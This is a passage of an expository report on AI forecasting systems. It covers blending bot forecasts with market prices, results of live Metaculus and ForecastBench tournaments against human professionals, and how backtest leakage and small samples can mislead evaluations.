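The four open models couldn't look anything up, so they had no way to find news that traders had missed, but Bridgewater's bot could search for it. *AIA Forecaster* fits a weighted average of the bot's forecast and the market price, with no negative weights, and scores it on each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

| Test set | Bot | Market | Combination | Weight on the bot |
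|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On MarketLiquid, the bot alone was clearly worse than the market, but averaging the two forecasts, with a third of the weight on the bot, improved on the market's score by about 4%. This is consistent with the rule for weighting two forecasts. Under that rule, a weight of 0.33 implies that the bot and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and a difference that large would give a combined score of 0.106.

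The gain of about 0.005 is more than ten times what the four open models added to Polymarket. Search is one likely reason. Another is that some of the markets described as "liquid" may have had little trading. Since a contract usually pays $1, a market could meet the 5,000-contract cutoff with less than $5,000 of trading. The interval for the weight may be too narrow, because the five forecasts about each market tend to be right or wrong together.

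The ForecastBench result rests on only 76 questions, too few to show that the market price adds nothing to the bot's forecast. On the questions used for fitting, the best mix can't score worse than the bot alone, because the fit could give the bot all the weight. The rise in score from 0.075 to 0.079 therefore comes from estimating the weight on too few questions. The interval for the weight even includes values that give the price more than half.

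The bot's prompt may also have already included the price. In a separate experiment on the same questions, the bot scored 0.085 without the price in its prompt and 0.075 with it. If the regression used forecasts made with the price, adding the price again would achieve little. But the full bot also rescales its forecasts, which could explain the better score even if the prompt didn't include the price.

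### Early combinations with human crowds

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues took a weighted average of their bot's forecasts and the human crowd's, giving the crowd four times the bot's weight. They chose this ratio on a separate validation set. On the full test set, the average scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone and 0.179 for the bot alone.

The unequal weights were essential. These scores imply that the bot and the crowd typically differed by about 24 percentage points, and that a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. When the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 30% and 70%, a plain average did slightly better than the crowd, scoring 0.237 against 0.24.

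In a follow-up to their test of twelve models, Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

An average fixes the crowd's weight in advance, while a model that sees the crowd's forecast has to determine how far to move toward it. GPT-4 and Claude 2 apparently did this less well than a fixed rule. Because the models are old and the questions were few, the result is weak evidence about whether a current model would make the same mistake.

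### Should the model see the market price?

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji also ran their models with the external forecast in the prompt, on the same 4,974 questions:

| | External forecast hidden | External forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Average gap from the external forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Correlation with the external forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
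| Brier improvement from combining the two | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

When the models were given the external forecast, they moved their own forecasts toward it and became more accurate, because the external forecast was better than theirs. But the benefit of combining the two afterwards fell by half, because the models' forecasts now contained less information that the external forecast lacked.

Murphy gives his bot the market price in its prompt as a starting point, and he reports that this substantially improves its accuracy on market questions. This is compatible with the other study's finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because the two measure different things. Murphy's bot combines the price with its own forecast as it reasons, and he doesn't average the result with the price afterwards, so the accuracy of that result is what matters. The figures that fell by half in the other study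 measure what a further step of averaging could add.

A developer who wants the best final forecast has to compare two procedures. One shows the model the external forecast, such as a market price, and uses the model's answer. The other hides the external forecast from the model and averages the two forecasts afterwards. Hiding it was clearly better for the four open models. Even when they saw the external forecast, they scored 0.0979, far worse than the external forecast itself.

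For a bot that searches, showing the price looks more promising. Bridgewater's experiment on the 76 ForecastBench questions gave these scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price, no search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

The model used the price well when it could search, but without search it would have done better to copy the price than to adjust it. An equal-weight average of the price and the searching model's own forecast would have scored about 0.079 if the two typically differed by 21 points, as on MarketLiquid. The average would have reached 0.075 only if they typically differed by about 25 points. This rough calculation suggests that showing the model the price did at least as well as averaging, though 76 questions are too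 few to separate 0.075 from 0.079.

Even a good bot that is given the market price may not beat it by much. On 200 market questions from autumn 2025, Murphy's bot scored 2.3 points higher than the market price on the Brier Index, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. All of the gain came from the November half of the questions, where the bot led by 5.1 points. It trailed by 0.1 in the October half. The overall lead amounts to about 1.6 in total squared error across the 200 questions, which could come from two or three events that the market got badly wrong. Two other bots with the price in their prompts, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored 1.9 and 0.6 points below the market on the half they each answered, and neither gap was significant. On dataset questions, Murphy's bot led by a clear 4.5 points, but over a weaker external forecast, which was only how often similar questions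 had resolved Yes.

Showing a model the consensus can also make its forecasts worse. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) reports a test in which models read companies' filings and forecast their earnings per share, which is an amount rather than a probability. Anchoring the models on the consensus of professional analysts brought their forecasts closer to the analysts' but further from the earnings the companies later reported. It also made the models 7.4 percentage points less likely to beat the best analyst.

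Hiding the market price from a bot also makes the bot's own skill easier to measure. When a bot has seen the price, a good score may mostly reflect the market's skill, and the Bridgewater team warns that this can mask real differences between bots. A developer who also plans to use the bot on questions with no market needs to know how well it forecasts alone.

### Do better models add more?

A more accurate model should be a better replacement for a crowd, but it may not improve the crowd's forecast more when the two are combined. Jeddi and colleagues (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, found that more accurate models also tend to agree more with human crowds. The table shows why this agreement matters, using a market with a Brier score of 0.100.

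| Model's Brier score | Typical gap from the market | Best weight on the model | Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.130 | 25 points | 0.26 | 0.0042 |
| 0.105 | 20 points | 0.44 | 0.0077 |
| 0.105 | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

If a developer replaces the first model with a much more accurate one whose forecasts still differ from the market's by 20 points, the benefit of combining the model's and market's forecasts nearly doubles. If the new model's forecasts differ by only 10 points, most of the benefit disappears.

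Two forecasters who both become more accurate will agree more, because their forecasts both move toward what actually happens, so models can come to agree more with people without copying them. But models also read people's predictions in their training data and in search results. Wang and colleagues describe a question about a film's opening weekend for which every published box-office forecast was too high. The models' searches returned those forecasts, and the models treated the few dissenting views as unlikely. If traders rely on the same forecasts, the market will share the error, and no weighting of the model and the market will remove it.

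A weight fitted for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, and estimating a new one takes data. By the earlier approximation, when the Brier score is near 0.10, the error from fitting one weight to 150 resolved questions raises the score by about 0.0007. That is much smaller than the 0.005 gain on MarketLiquid, but larger than the 0.0004 gain from adding the four open models to Polymarket's prices.

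## What do live tournaments show, and how far can backtests be trusted?

Most of the measured gains from averaging, rescaling and blending come from backtests on questions that had already been resolved. Live tournaments are a harder test because bots must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Since 2024, the best bots in these tournaments have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. It is much less clear how much of that progress came from processing the forecasts and how much from better models and search.

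### The record against professionals

Schoenegger and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a constant forecast of 50% in a 2023 Metaculus tournament. Metaculus began comparing bots with professional forecasters in 2024. The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, its reports on earlier seasons and Wilson's report on the summer season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

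| Season | Bots | Score | 95% interval | Score on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Nine | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | One | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | Ten | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | Ten | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | Ten | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.5 |
| Summer 2026 | Ten | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | – |

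The summer interval is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. There is no score for fall 2025. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bot "team" was a single bot, because Metaculus then allowed smaller teams and the top bot had scored better alone than with others added.

Metaculus illustrates what −8.9 means with events that have a true probability of 10%. A forecaster who says 1.9% half the time and 27% the other half would trail someone who always says 10% by about 8.9 points.

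The drop in early 2025 came largely from a change in the questions. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus then added numeric and multiple-choice ones. Bots did very badly on multiple choice. Wilson and Bash found that bots scored −37.5 on these questions in the first quarter of 2025, and the score in the second quarter was −32.9. On yes-or-no questions, bots scored between about −9 and −15 in all four early seasons. Metaculus also suggests that the professionals improved as they got used to working as a team.

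The rise of nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The further rise in summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). Neither 2026 result shows that the two sides are equally good, since the spring interval still includes a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals.

The spring results also contain some live evidence for pooling. On Metaculus's peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others, the ten professionals averaged 22.6 as individuals. Six of the ten bots on the team were among the top 20 individuals and averaged 18.0, while the other four placed lower. Yet the bots' combined forecast trailed the professionals' by only 1.25 points, so pooling apparently helped the bots more. This is probably because the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they had already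 shared much of their information before Metaculus combined their forecasts. The comparison is rough because some bots skipped questions.

### Why recalibration couldn't have closed the gap in 2024

The single bot from late 2024, pgodzinai, was built by a software engineer named Phil Godzin. It ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times on each question, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. It also forecast related questions together so that the probabilities of rival outcomes would be consistent. Godzin suspects that this step explains much of the bot's success.

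Both the bot pgodzinai and the professionals were well calibrated, but the professionals were much better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for questions that resolved Yes than for those that resolved No, while the bot's was only 26 points higher. Extremizing would have widened the bot's gap but made its forecasts overconfident, so catching up required better information.

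One question shows both the bot's weakness and the role of luck. The professionals gave Nvidia a 72% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The bot gave it 3%, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points. That is an average of about 1.3 points per question over the season's 96 shared questions, as much as the professionals' whole lead in spring 2026.

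### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen. De Neufville also reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on August 20 with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won.

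Cup rankings are weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals. They add up scores over all questions, so they reward forecasters who answer everything. Metaculus's own entry in the spring Cup ranked 33rd of 1,130 overall, and also 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. A single question can also move a ranking a long way. In a similar contest with 617 participants in early 2025, Metaculus's o1 bot rose from 34th to 25th after the resolution of one question about how high Metaculus's bots would rank.

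ForecastBench results are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI had the top system, which also became the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute's one-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, particularly because the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions.

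Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also asked whether the leading systems mostly copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

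Dominus investigated copying by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none were significantly more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a significant lead, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Each lead is significant if tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. The difference between their scores is far too small to rank one above the other.

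### What can surveys of bot makers show?

Live tournaments score whole bots, and the strongest bots usually do several things well at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of averaging. Metaculus surveys bot makers about their methods after each season, and the answers seem to favor averaging. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in fall 2025, 86% of prize winners combined several forecasts, and winners made about 28 model calls per question compared with 7 for non-winners (p = 0.022).

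The 86% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many non-winners also combined forecasts. Metaculus heard from only ten non-winners. If eight or nine of them combined forecasts too, averaging had little to do with who won.

The number of model calls is no better a measure of averaging, because bots also use calls for research and criticism. Developers who spend more on calls may also pay for better models. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of winners spent about $0.50.

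Other seasons' surveys don't settle the matter:

| Season | Finding | Bots in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 76% of winners repeated model calls and took a mean or median | 13 |
| Q1 2025 | More calls went with slightly better rank (correlation 0.27) | 11 |
| Spring 2026 | More calls went with slightly better scores (0.20) | 41 |
| Spring 2026 | Combining forecasts went with slightly worse scores (−0.19) | 41 |
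| Spring 2026 | Combining different models made little difference (−0.10) | 41 |

Metaculus notes that none of the spring correlations was statistically significant. Even the strongest, with using GPT-5.4 (0.42), was not significant after correction for multiple testing. With 41 bots, the true correlation for combining forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.13. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 190 bots, more than have ever answered the survey.

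Metaculus's own simple bots, which combine five runs of one fixed prompt, provide better evidence. The best of them placed 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Because these bots combined forecasts throughout, their rivals must have overtaken them mainly by other means, such as better research. In fall 2025, the top five bots beat a simple bot built on the same model by 5 to 11 peer points per question.

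The same thing happened in early 2025 with an older model, GPT-4o. A bot called twsummerbot, which let the model call tools as it worked, averaged 5.5 peer points, while Metaculus's simple bot averaged −5.5. Averaging runs could explain part of such gaps if the better bots' runs were more varied, but it's unlikely to explain 11 points. With a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, as in Bridgewater's bot, averaging would add only one or two peer points per question.

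Ordinary errors can also outweigh these gains. The developer of nostreambot traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a units error, and estimated that the bot had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

### How backtests go wrong

Backtests can isolate the effect of a single method, but only if the model gets no information from after the forecast date. Date filters on search engines are unreliable because web pages change. A page published in March may include a result added in June or a sidebar with current headlines, and the filter will still date it to March. Search rankings can leak information too. If an obscure official resigns in June, people will read and link to old articles about them, and a search limited to March may then put those articles first.

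The model's memory is another source of leakage, and telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't fix this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to pretend they didn't know an outcome and models that really didn't.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem, in which the choice of questions can give away the answers. If a researcher in 2026 finds a resolved question about whether something will happen by 2040, the answer is almost certainly Yes, since such a question normally can't resolve No before its deadline. Paleka and colleagues also warn that good scores may not carry over to real use even without leakage. A model may copy human forecasts that won't always be available, or bet boldly on one event, such as an election, that decides many of the questions.

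In a Financial Times backtest described in *Not So Fast*, an AI system matched the market's accuracy on US interest-rate decisions, but its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Copying the market this way doesn't show that the system could forecast questions that have no market.

Even a little leakage could affect a backtest score. The Bridgewater team audited its own bot and found information from after the forecast date in 1.65% of search results. If a bot reads 20 results per question and leaks occur at random, about 28% of questions will include at least one. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many don't reveal the answer. But if leaks revealed the answers to 4% of questions for a bot with a Brier score of 0.114, its score would improve by about 0.0046, slightly more than Bridgewater's bot gained from averaging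 ten runs.

Leakage can also make the wrong method look best. Suppose nine runs forecast 60%, and a tenth finds a leaked page and forecasts 99% for an event that did happen:

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 0.160 |
| Mean | 64% | 0.130 |
| Log-odds pool | 70% | 0.093 |
| Judge that adopts the outlier | 99% | 0.0001 |

A judge that selects a lone forecast of 99% scores well in a backtest when that forecast came from a page that leaked the answer. Live questions have no leaked pages, so a lone 99% is more likely to be a mistake. The same bias affects comparisons between models. A model that searches more persistently will find more leaked pages, so its lead in a backtest may disappear in live use.

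A backtest can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Metaculus searched automatically for a better GPT-4.1 prompt, judging prompts by how close their forecasts came to the human crowd's. The winning prompt beat the original on that test, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the original. The difference may be partly luck, but the improvement didn't carry over.

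Backtests are useful for discarding bad ideas and detecting large effects. Bridgewater's backtests suggested that search matters a great deal, and the effect was also large in a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, where removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. Backtests are much less reliable for choosing between methods whose scores differ by a few thousandths.

### Why small gains need paired comparisons

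Even a clean test can miss a small gain, because scores vary far more between questions (62% of the variance in Murphy's experiment) than between versions of a bot. If two methods are tested on different questions, the better one can easily score worse by chance.

A paired comparison scores both methods on the same questions and analyzes the difference between their scores on each one. That difference is small whenever the forecasts are close, however hard the question is. If two forecasts are 10 percentage points apart, the outcome can change the difference by only 0.20, whereas it can change a single forecast's score by up to 1.

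The table shows roughly how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain. The calculation assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 in a method's scores on single questions, a typical gap of 10 points between the two methods' forecasts, and an average Brier score of about 0.11.

| True gain in Brier score | Different questions (for each method) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1,600 | 90 |
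| 0.010 | 6,300 | 340 |
| 0.005 | 25,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.002 | 157,000 | 8,600 |

Related questions count for less than independent ones, so real tests need more.

FutureEval's comparison with professionals is already paired, but it has only about 100 questions a season. If scores varied as much as they did in spring 2026, detecting a true difference of one point between two teams would take about 2,600 questions, or 26 seasons. The tournament can therefore detect the bots' 19-point improvement in a year, but is too small to detect a one-point gain from a new pooling rule.

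ForecastBench has run one large paired test of a method, giving its baseline models the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. Adding the price improved the Brier Index in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Even with the price, the models typically scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it.

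### Which methods have live evidence?

| Method | Best live evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a market price | ForecastBench's paired test | Those models still did worse than the price |
| Pooling different bots | FutureEval teams of two to ten beat the top bot in spring 2026 | The top bot did better alone in late 2024 |
| Platt scaling | Metaculus improved the Brier scores of bots' live forecasts by 0.016 | Applied after the tournaments ended |
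| Learned weights | Peng and colleagues' pools of forecasts from ForecastBench | Fitted after the outcomes were known |
| Averaging one model's runs | Most prize winners do it | No comparison with single runs |
| A judge model | Cassi's leading system includes one | No comparison without the judge |
| Caps and extremizing | Survey correlations | Caps looked good in one season and useless in the next |

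Live evidence is less important for averaging one model's runs than for the other methods, because the averaged forecast's Brier score is mathematically guaranteed to be at least as good as the average Brier score of the individual runs. Extremizing and judge models have no such guarantee.

Metaculus already runs the kind of test that could fill most of these gaps. In spring 2026 it entered eight pairs of bots, and the two bots in each pair differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot that reasoned more won in every pair (p = 0.004), although the pairs all answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent. A developer could test processing methods this way by entering three bots that share the same five runs. The first would submit the forecast from one run, the second the mean of all five, and the third an extremized version of that mean. Because the bots share runs,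 the test would cost hardly more than entering one bot.
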